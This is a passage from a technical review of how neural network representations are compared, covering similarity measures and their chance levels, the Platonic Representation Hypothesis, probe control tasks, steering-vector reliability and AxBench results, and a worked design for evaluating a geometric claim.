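Rank agreement is the correlation between the two columns after replacing each distance by its rank. Here it is 0.89. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of an input's $k$ nearest inputs that are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. With $k=1$ it is 1 here, because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

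Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, uses inner products instead of distances. After centring the activations, write $K_{ij}$ for the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model and $L_{ij}$ for the same quantity in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}.$$

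This is the cosine between the two tables, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.97 in the example. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed that adding a centring step to the comparison of distance tables makes it equivalent to CKA, but in their usual forms the two give different numbers. The same two models can therefore score 0.89, 0.97 or 1, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. Rotating a model's activations or rescaling them all by a common factor leaves all three measures unchanged, but stretching them unevenly can change all three.

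### Scores that any two models would get

A similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map does not depend on the choice of coordinates. However, Kornblith and colleagues showed that such a measure cannot detect meaningful similarity when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. Yao and colleagues give the exact condition for this failure, which is that the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and the inputs' activations are linearly independent in both models.

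Suppose two models each represent three inputs in three dimensions. If the activations are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in one model and any linearly independent vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the other, the matrix with columns $a$, $b$ and $c$ maps the first set exactly onto the second. A similarity measure that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore score the two models as identical, even if the inputs in one of them are shuffled. The same will normally happen with 200 passages and models 4,096 dimensions wide.

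CKA does not have this problem, but its score for unrelated models is not zero. For $n$ random vectors in $d$ dimensions, independent in the two models, it is about

$$\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With 200 inputs, the chance level is 0.33 for 100 dimensions and 0.91 for 2,000. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so each model's table of similarities between inputs has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, which lowers the chance level but not to zero. Rank agreement leaves out the diagonal, and its chance level is zero. Shuffling the inputs in one model and recomputing the score gives an estimate of the chance level for any measure.

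### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality" in their representation spaces. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more visual tasks shared more nearest neighbours with each other. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

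The highest of these scores was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap below 1 reflects noise or real differences between the models. Two lists of $k$ neighbours chosen at random from $n$ inputs overlap by about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,000. A score of 0.16 would be far above that, but 84% of the neighbours would still differ. More detailed captions raised the score, as expected if two models' representations can match only on information that both models receive.

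Huh and colleagues offer one candidate for the end point. The pointwise mutual information of two events is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

so events that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict have a PMI of $\log 8$, or 2.08. Contrastive learning trains a network to tell observations that occurred close together from unrelated ones. Huh and colleagues show that, in an idealised world, the inner products of such a network's vectors approach the PMI, apart from a constant. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and descriptions have the same PMI, and networks trained on either should end up with the same inner products. This is a definite prediction, and it resembles Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months. But the derivation covers contrastive learners and not next-token prediction, and real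 captions leave out most of what a picture shows.

The general hypothesis is less definite. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Yao and colleagues point out that Huh and colleagues never say which maps count as mere changes of description. Convergence is nearly trivial for small samples if all invertible linear maps count, but models with different widths and tokenizers will generally fail to converge if only isometries count. Two models may also agree on one set of inputs and disagree on another.

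Later tests have weakened the evidence for convergence with scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that better performance goes with greater similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, which is a serious problem for a claim about representations in general. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that chance similarity grows with a model's width, which can make larger models appear to converge. Picozzi reproduced this effect in the middle layers of ten language models. Shuffled inputs still gave an average CKA of 0.316, and the unadjusted score rose from 0.35 to 0.73 as the models got larger. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a correlation between a model's states and the world fits several accounts of what those states represent, and that measuring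 more correlations does not decide between them.

Language and vision models still show some agreement on a measure whose chance level is zero. Picozzi compared distances among 100 concrete concepts in two language models with distances among photographs of them in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. The rank agreement was 0.39, and 84% of it remained after controlling for how often the concepts' names occur together in text. This is better evidence than a rising CKA, but a coarse division into animals, plants and vehicles might be enough to produce the agreement.

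### What equal predictions imply

For language models there is also a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem from earlier work by Geoffrey Roeder and others. It concerns two models of the same width $d$ that give every token the same probability after every prompt. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and $d$ other tokens, and let the columns of a matrix $L$ be the differences $\gamma(y_i)-\gamma(y_0)$ between their unembedding vectors. The product $L^\top\lambda(x)$ then lists the log-odds of the $d$ tokens against the reference token. Marking the second model's quantities with a prime, equal predictions mean

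$$L^\top\lambda(x)=L'^\top\lambda'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top\lambda'(x)=A\,\lambda'(x).$$

Because the matrix $A$ is the same for every prompt, the final activations of the two models differ only by a linear map. This map is invertible if the final activations also span the space. The proof requires $d$ tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy for a model such as GPT-2, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

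An invertible linear map keeps parallel vectors parallel. So if the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one model's unembedding vectors, it is parallel in every model of that width with the same predictions. *All or None* (Emanuele Marconato and others, 2025) studies linear properties like this one, which hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. Ordinary cosines can differ between such models because the linear map between them may stretch the space, but angles under the causal inner product stay the same.

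The theorem does not apply to earlier layers. Two models could also reach the same final activations by quite different computations.

### Why nearly equal predictions are not enough

No two separately trained models make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their representations remain dissimilar. A version of their construction uses two dimensions and four tokens, "red", "green", "blue" and "white". In model A, the tokens' unembedding vectors point east, north, west and south, respectively. Model B swaps the directions of "green" and "blue". All unembedding vectors have length $\rho$. Each of four prompts has one of the colours as its answer, and its final activation has length one and points in the direction of that colour's unembedding vector.

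| $\rho$ | Probability of the right answer in both models | KL divergence between the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 |

As $\rho$ grows, the two models' predictions become almost identical, but their final activations do not change. No linear map turns A's activations into B's. The activation for "red" is (1, 0) in both models, so a linear map would have to send (−1, 0) to itself. But the activation for "blue" is (−1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. The rank agreement between the two tables of distances is −0.5 for every value of $\rho$.

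The models disagree about unlikely tokens. After a prompt whose answer is "red", the log-odds of "green" against "blue" are $\rho$ in model A and $-\rho$ in model B. This disagreement grows with $\rho$, but both words become so improbable that it barely affects the KL divergence. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance between models, based on how log-probabilities vary, and prove that models close by that measure do have similar representations.

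The problem also occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well but had substantially different representations, apparently for a similar reason. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. Language probably constrains a model more than image labels do, because several next words are usually plausible and the odds between them affect the training loss. But most of the vocabulary is very unlikely at any given position, and the odds between two such words hardly affect the loss.

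### Picozzi's ten models

Picozzi applied rank agreement to the predictions themselves. For each model, the distance between two passages is the length of the shortest path between their next-token predictions under the Fisher metric,

$$d_{ij}=2\arccos\sum_y\sqrt{p_i(y)\,p_j(y)}.$$

Each distance is between two predictions of the same model, so models with different tokenizers can be compared. The ten models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters and included transformers, state-space models and recurrent models. On 200 Wikipedia passages cut off in mid-sentence, the mean rank agreement between models was 0.88 for distances between predictions. For cosine distances between activations, it was 0.62 in the middle layers and 0.61 at the last layer. When Picozzi converted the predictions into probabilities for the first byte of the remaining text, which gives all models the same set of outcomes,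 agreement between models with different tokenizers was 0.91.

Predictions agree better than activations in these results, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Picozzi also reports three measures for 160 passages made from templates:

| Measure | Predictions | Middle-layer activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rank agreement | 0.935 | 0.755 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| CKA | 0.975 | 0.935 |

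CKA's two values are hard to interpret because of its chance level. But CKA centres the activations, whereas cosine distances without centring can mostly reflect a large vector that the activations share. Picozzi found that subtracting the average from the unembedding vectors raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885. The figure of 0.62 may therefore understate how similar the activations are, and repeating the comparison with centred activations would help settle this.

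Picozzi attributes the lower agreement in the middle layers to the arbitrary coordinates of activations. In a test on the template passages, random invertible maps lowered the rank agreement of activations by up to 28% but did not change that of predictions. However, normalisation prevents the residual stream from absorbing most such maps, and the rotations it does allow do not change cosines. Arbitrary coordinates are therefore a poor explanation for the lower agreement. The models' activations may instead be organised differently in those layers.

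### How much of the 0.88 follows from good prediction

If two models predicted text perfectly, their tables of distances would be identical and the rank agreement would be 1. Picozzi proves an approximate version. Let $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ be the average KL divergences of two models from the true distribution of next tokens, and measure the distance between two predictions by $\|\sqrt p-\sqrt q\|$. Then

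$$\mathbb{E}\big[(d_A-d_B)^2\big]\le 4(\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B).$$

Accurate models must therefore have nearly the same distances, but the order of those distances can differ. In the example with four colours, all distances between predictions approach the same value as $\rho$ grows, so their order depends on tiny differences. The rank agreement between the tables of predictions is then −0.5 as well, even though the models are almost indistinguishable. The ranks must agree only if the true distances differ by more than the models' errors.

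Picozzi's models are too inaccurate for this guarantee to apply. In ten pairs of models with the same tokenizer, the median distance between the two models' predictions for the same passage was 0.30 to 0.71, out of a possible 1.41. The overlaps between passages that determine the ranking typically differed by only 0.08 to 0.14, so in the worst case the models' disagreements could scramble the ranking completely. The ranking survives because a model's deviation on one passage is almost unrelated to its predictions for the others, so the errors mostly cancel. High agreement therefore requires models that are reasonably accurate and whose errors are unsystematic, and the theorem does not guarantee that the errors are unsystematic.

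Better predictors do agree more. Picozzi compared four models from the Pythia family with a larger one, Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion parameters:

| Model | Median distance from Pythia-6.9B's predictions | Rank agreement with Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.93 |

Another analysis asks how much of the agreement between two models disappears when one controls for a third. A third model with 2.8 billion parameters accounted for 54% of it, and models with 7 billion parameters from other families for 41 to 42%. It may seem that half of the agreement is left to explain, but a simple calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose that all models are equally noisy copies of one common table, with independent errors, and that any two correlate at 0.88. Controlling for a third copy then lowers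 the correlation between the other two to

$$\frac{0.88-0.88^2}{1-0.88^2}=0.47,$$

a fall of 47%. Picozzi's figures are about what one would expect if the models share a single pattern and nothing else. On natural text, a third model trained on the same data as the other two had no clear advantage, so the pattern probably comes from the language more than from a particular training set.

A controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Picozzi trained three architectures on pairs of small artificial languages with known probabilities. The distances changed almost exactly as predicted when the language changed, and hardly at all when the architecture did. But this result mainly confirms the theorem above. The experiment required each model to be accurate, and the theorem implies that any model that accurate must have distances closer to those of the language it was trained on than to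 those of the other language.

Similar predictions also explain most of the agreement on directions. Picozzi took the six directions that most affect each model's output and compared the changes in word probabilities they produce. The overlap between model families was 0.698, and it fell only to 0.636 when the directions were randomised while preserving how strongly each word's probability changed. So only about 9% of the overlap is evidence that the models share directions beyond what similar probabilities produce.

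The shared distances have little to do with what the passages are about. Picozzi averaged the models' distance tables and compared the result with distances from a sentence encoder, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The correlation was 0.044 on the Wikipedia passages. It rose to 0.44 on prompts whose next token answers a factual question, and about half of that remained after controlling for wording. This is expected because the distances depend only on next-token predictions. For the same reason, two models that made the same predictions would have identical distances, even if they arrived at those predictions in unrelated ways.

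## Evaluations that would show a geometric quantity is informative

Picozzi's distances between predictions agree closely across models, but on ordinary text they are almost unrelated to what the passages are about. Whether such a distance is informative depends on what someone wants to learn from it. The five tests below help to decide this, and they work best in order because a later result is hard to interpret if the quantity has failed an earlier test.

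| Test | What failure means |
|---|---|
| Fixed definition | Two people can compute different values and both be right, so no result counts against the claim |
| Comparison with chance | The value may come from the number of dimensions or from the procedure |
| Prediction of unseen behaviour, beyond simpler measures | The quantity may describe the data it came from, or repeat what word counts already reveal |
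| Intervention with matched effect | The model may not use what the quantity measures, or a cruder change may work as well |
| Stability across prompts and training runs | The finding describes one wording or one set of weights |

### Fixing the definition

Lee and colleagues want a claim to specify the model, layer, feature and texts, as well as how errors are scored and how many are tolerated. A probe with 92% accuracy shows a linear representation if the tolerance is 10% errors, but not if it is 5%. Someone who sees the accuracy first can choose a tolerance that makes the claim true. The claim should also state whether it means that the feature can be read from the representation or that the model uses it.

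Yao and colleagues want every claim to specify the changes of coordinates under which it remains true, and they measure a claim's strength by the largest set of such changes. "These two directions are at right angles" is weaker than "these two subspaces share a plane" because an uneven stretch can destroy the right angle but not the shared plane.

### Effective dimension and the size of a chance cosine

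Suppose two concept vectors in a model with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions have a cosine of 0.08. The cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, here 0.016, so 0.08 is five standard deviations from zero. But this baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If they effectively fill only 100, the standard deviation is 0.1, and random vectors would have a cosine at least as far from zero as 0.08 about 42% of the time.

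The right number of dimensions follows from the variances. Take two independent random vectors that average zero and have variances $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along the principal axes. Their inner product has variance $\sum v_i^2$, and their squared lengths average $\sum v_i$. If the lengths don't vary much, the variance of the cosine is therefore about

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i^2}{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}=\frac1D,\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_i v_i\big)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

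$D$ is the participation ratio, a common measure of effective dimension.

| Variances along 4,096 axes | Effective dimension | Standard deviation of a chance cosine | A cosine of 0.08, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 4,096 | 0.016 | 5.1 |
| One axis has 100 times the variance of each other axis | about 1,250 | 0.028 | 2.8 |
| 100 equal, the rest zero | 100 | 0.100 | 0.8 |

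In the middle row, the large axis has only 2.4% of the total variance but reduces the effective dimension by more than two thirds. The 1,250 largest axes together explain only about a third of the variance. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) describes the participation ratio as roughly the number of dimensions needed to explain 80 to 90% of the variance, which is a poor guide in this case.

The variances have to come from vectors of the same kind as the ones being tested. If the test compares two differences between average activations, the variances should be computed from many such differences for unrelated concepts, not from the activations themselves. The number of comparisons also matters, because 27 concepts form 351 pairs, and about 16 of those would lie more than two standard deviations from zero by chance if the cosines followed a bell curve centered on zero.

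Comparing a result with a formula for the value expected by chance is only a first check, because the procedure itself can also create structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found right angles even in random numbers. A better comparison repeats the whole procedure with shuffled labels or vectors. Even a clear difference from chance supports only a limited conclusion. Lee and colleagues point out that rejecting the hypothesis that vectors follow a multidimensional bell curve does not show that concepts are directions, since vectors in seven tight clusters would also lead to rejection.

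### Control tasks for probes

Probes need their own chance comparison, because a flexible probe can learn a task unrelated to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced one for ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. A probe can do this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

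| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because the same probe learns arbitrary tags almost as well. The linear probe's accuracy is more convincing, although that probe also memorises a good deal. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the arbitrary ones, can also reverse a conclusion about which layer better represents parts of speech. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to recognise from it.

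A probe that fails this test may still detect information that is present along with the word's identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task itself. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language.

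A control should target the specific shortcut a probe might be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying over an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using only position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 probes had a positive margin, so position alone cannot explain their success.

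### Predicting behaviour beyond simpler measures

A quantity can differ from chance and still add nothing to what a much simpler method provides. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well various methods detect 500 concepts in text, using activations from two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. A linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.940, and projecting onto the difference between average activations gave 0.942. A classifier that used only word counts, and no activations, reached 0.914. Guessing gives 0.5, so word counts alone were enough to achieve most of the probe's improvement over chance.

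Geometry makes a more specific prediction in a theory of learning from few examples. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, consider a classifier that averages $m$ examples of each of two new categories and assigns every further item to the nearer average. For items of category $a$, the error rate is the area of a bell curve's tail beyond

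$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac12\,\frac{s+(R_b^2/R_a^2-1)/m}{\sqrt{1/(D_a m)+o_b/m+o_a}},$$

leaving out minor terms. $R_a$ and $R_b$ measure the spread of each category, and $s$ is the squared distance between their centres divided by $R_a^2$. $D_a$ is the effective dimension of category $a$. The terms $o_a$ and $o_b$ measure how much each category varies along the line between the centres.

With equal spreads and no overlap, this reduces to $\tfrac12 s\sqrt{D_a m}$. For $s=0.4$ and one example per category, raising the effective dimension from 25 to 100 raises this value from 1 to 2 and lowers the error rate from 16% to 2.3%. More dimensions help because the variation within a category spreads over more directions, so less of it falls along the direction that separates the two categories.

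Sorscher and colleagues found that the theory accurately predicted errors in image-recognition networks. In one network, five examples per category were enough to tell apart pairs of new categories with 98.6% accuracy. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, applied the theory to several layers of LLaMa-3-8B and confirmed that it also applies to an OpenAI text-embedding model. The theory gives a geometric quantity a definite meaning, but this quantity predicts the errors of a classifier that researchers attach to the activations, and the language model itself may make different errors.

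*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) labels sentences by which side of a principal axis their activations fall on, then gives a model labelled examples in a prompt and asks it to label another sentence. Averaged over eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, accuracy was much higher for axes 1, 2, 4 and 8 than for axes 32, 128 and 512. The axes were computed before the model saw any labelled examples, so this is a real prediction. A comparison with simpler measures would make it stronger, because a high-variance axis may track something as obvious as sentence length or topic.

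Xiong and colleagues also report that, in the last layer, accuracy rose with how easily a flat boundary could separate the two classes (correlation 0.83) and fell with the dimension of each class (−0.87). These correlations are larger but less informative because the model's answer is nearly complete by the last layer. A model that answers correctly will tend to have separate activations for the two answers there.

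The negative correlation with dimension seems to contradict Sorscher and colleagues' formula, in which more dimensions reduce errors if everything else stays fixed. But in Xiong and colleagues' data, the classes also became more compact and moved apart as their dimension fell. The two groups may also mean different things by dimension. Xiong and colleagues draw on a theory in which, according to *The Geometry of Prompting*, dimension need not match the intuitive notion. A geometric measure can therefore predict accuracy well in two studies but with opposite signs, so someone who wants to use it for a new task needs to know which other quantities will change with it.

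*Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) comes closest to the ideal test. It uses the angles between concept directions to predict which combinations of concepts a model will handle badly, without running the model on those combinations. It reasons that overlapping directions interfere when the model needs both concepts at once, and it reports success on several tasks. A simpler predictor to compare with the angles would be how often the concepts occur together in text, since word statistics also shape the angles.

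### Steering vectors that work on average

Steering tests whether moving a representation along a direction changes the model's behaviour. The average effect can hide prompts where steering has the opposite effect to the one intended. For example, if two thirds of prompts move by 2 in the desired direction and one third move by 1 in the opposite direction, the average is still 1.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual prompts, using 40 sets of questions with two possible answers. One answer showed a behaviour such as willingness to accept correction. For each question, they added a steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference between the two answers' scores as strength increased. A positive slope means the vector works as intended. In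 several sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Some of this variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Vectors often worked better when the desired answer was "Yes" rather than "No", or had one of the labels A and B rather than the other, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the answers and labels in the examples. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the measurement in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets and one of the same models, Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets.

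A vector $v$ can have the opposite of its intended effect on some prompts even if the calculation is correct. A small step $\lambda v$ changes the score difference on prompt $x$ by about $\lambda\,v\cdot g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient at that prompt, so the effect reverses when the angle between $g(x)$ and $v$ is more than 90 degrees. Evidence that a direction controls a behaviour should therefore include the share of prompts on which the score difference changes as intended, as well as the average change.

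Braun and colleagues found two geometric measures that predict where steering works. Their steering vector is the average of the activation differences from individual examples. Steering was stronger and more reliable when these differences had high cosines with the steering vector, and when activations with and without the behaviour separated clearly along it. Because each difference is part of the average, the cosine expected by chance is above zero. For 250 unrelated differences of equal length, it is $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.06.

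Braun's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The data don't establish this. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could also be poor examples or a set of questions that mixes several behaviours, and either would also scatter the differences. The measures are still useful as a diagnostic whatever the cause, because one can compute them before steering.

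### AxBench: steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A direction that changes behaviour may still be a poor way to control it. Wu and colleagues compared steering to asking the model for the concept and to fine-tuning. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the strength that scored best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

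| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trains a low-rank change to activations) | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (trains a low-rank change to weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trains one vector to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
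| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

An answer with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so the probe's average of 0.098 means that at most about 10% of its answers were even minimally acceptable on all three counts. For prompting, at least 45% were. Prompting's score also rose from about 0.7 on the 2-billion-parameter model to almost 1.1 on the 9-billion-parameter model, while the difference of means did not improve, so the gap may be wider in today's much larger models.

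These scores are stronger evidence against the particular vectors tested than against changing activations in general, since LoReFT also changes activations and did better than LoRA. Later work supports this reading. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained an activation shift for each of the 500 concepts on the smaller model and came within 6% of LoRA's score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score by using supervision to select and label the features, so the original low score was partly due to poor feature descriptions.

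Prompting's lead has also shrunk. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger model and got 1.079, almost the same as the original result. But *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a method to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, and it beat both prompting and LoRA at layer 20 in both models. It beat prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, but in the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

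That trade-off is why steering methods need to be compared at equal effect. A method can raise its combined score by steering more strongly, without being more precise. It is fairer to set each method to the same concept score and then compare relevance and fluency, much as FishBack's evaluation compared off-target change at equal effect on verb forms. Wu and colleagues plotted concept score against relevance for the steering methods, and ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at every level of relevance.

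### Stability across prompts and training runs

Collecting more examples of the same kind can make a direction look more stable than it is. Braun and colleagues found that two steering vectors computed from separate samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine above 0.99. When they kept the same questions but changed the prompt format, for instance by adding an instruction or worked examples, the cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so the higher figure shows only that the samples were large enough for one format.

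Tan and colleagues tested whether a steering vector computed under one prompt still works under another, such as one that tells the model to avoid the behaviour the vector is meant to promote. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly kept working, but less well on average, and a few failed. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

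Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. This is some evidence that steerability depends on the behaviour, but it doesn't show that separate training runs produce the same geometry. Repeating the analysis on the same architecture with several random seeds would test that, but few studies do this, as Yao and colleagues complain. Checking that a modified model gives the same outputs as before is also not enough, because Mackey and colleagues show that a readout can depend on regions of activation space that the model's activations do not normally reach.

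### Information without control, and control without information

A direction used to flag deceptive answers only has to predict deception well, while one used for steering only has to change the model's output as intended when added to an activation. In AxBench, the linear probe detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than nearly all of them. Improving detection does not reliably improve steering, either. Choosing sparse autoencoder features with labelled examples raised their detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered their steering score.

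Clear cases of control without information are harder to find. The nearest in AxBench is ReFT-r1 at layer 31 of the larger model. Its AUROC of 0.869 was below the 0.912 achieved by counting words, but its steering score of 0.401 was four times the probe's. Braun and colleagues' vectors are another case. Vectors from different prompt formats steered about equally well, even though two of them were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.07. These vectors are useful for control, but none of them identifies a unique direction for the behaviour.

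### A full evaluation of one claim

Testing the claim that closer activations give more similar answers requires several decisions. Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 questions and records its 4,096-dimensional activation in a middle layer at the end of each one. The model writes several answers to each question, and people who don't know the distances between activations rate how similar in meaning the answers to different questions are.

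The evaluation should compare at least three distances: ordinary Euclidean distance, Euclidean distance after whitening the activations, and an output-based distance that uses the pullback metric. The covariance for whitening has to come from many other texts, because whitening the 1,000 questions with their own covariance would make them all exactly equally far apart in a space this large. The output-based distance should cover about the first ten tokens of the answer, since many answers begin with the same word.

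Vector length is a likely confound, and keeping only questions whose activations have nearly the same length removes most of it. Word overlap is another, because questions that share words tend to have both similar activations and similar answers. If $r_{da}$ is the correlation between closeness and answer similarity, $r_{do}$ that between closeness and overlap, and $r_{oa}$ that between overlap and answer similarity, the correlation that remains after controlling for overlap is

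$$\frac{r_{da}-r_{do}\,r_{oa}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{do}^2)(1-r_{oa}^2)}}.$$

The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation, with $r_{oa}=0.50$.

| Distance | Closeness and answer similarity | Closeness and word overlap | Closeness and answers, controlling for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Whitened | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Output-based | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

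On these numbers, Euclidean distance looks better than whitened distance only if we don't control for word overlap. The original claim would still be true of Euclidean distance, but it would be of little use because counting shared words would predict the answers better.

The researcher can find the chance level by shuffling which answers belong to which question and repeating the calculation many times. The 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs, but each question is in 999 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. Error bars should therefore come from resampling questions rather than pairs. For the same reason, the researcher should use one set of questions to choose the layer or number of tokens and another to compute the final correlation.

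An intervention can test the distance more directly. The researcher pushes an activation in many directions, each time just far enough to lower the similarity between the new and original answers to 0.8. If the distance tracks changes in the answers, these steps should all have about the same length. If some are twenty times as long as others, the distance poorly predicts the effect of a change, even if it correlates well with differences in answers across ordinary questions.

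Finally, the researcher would repeat the measurements with reworded questions and on a model trained with another random seed. If the order of the three distances changes with the wording, the result applies only to the original 1,000 prompts. If it changes only with the seed, the distance that performed best may still be useful for monitoring the first model, but each new model would need its own evaluation.
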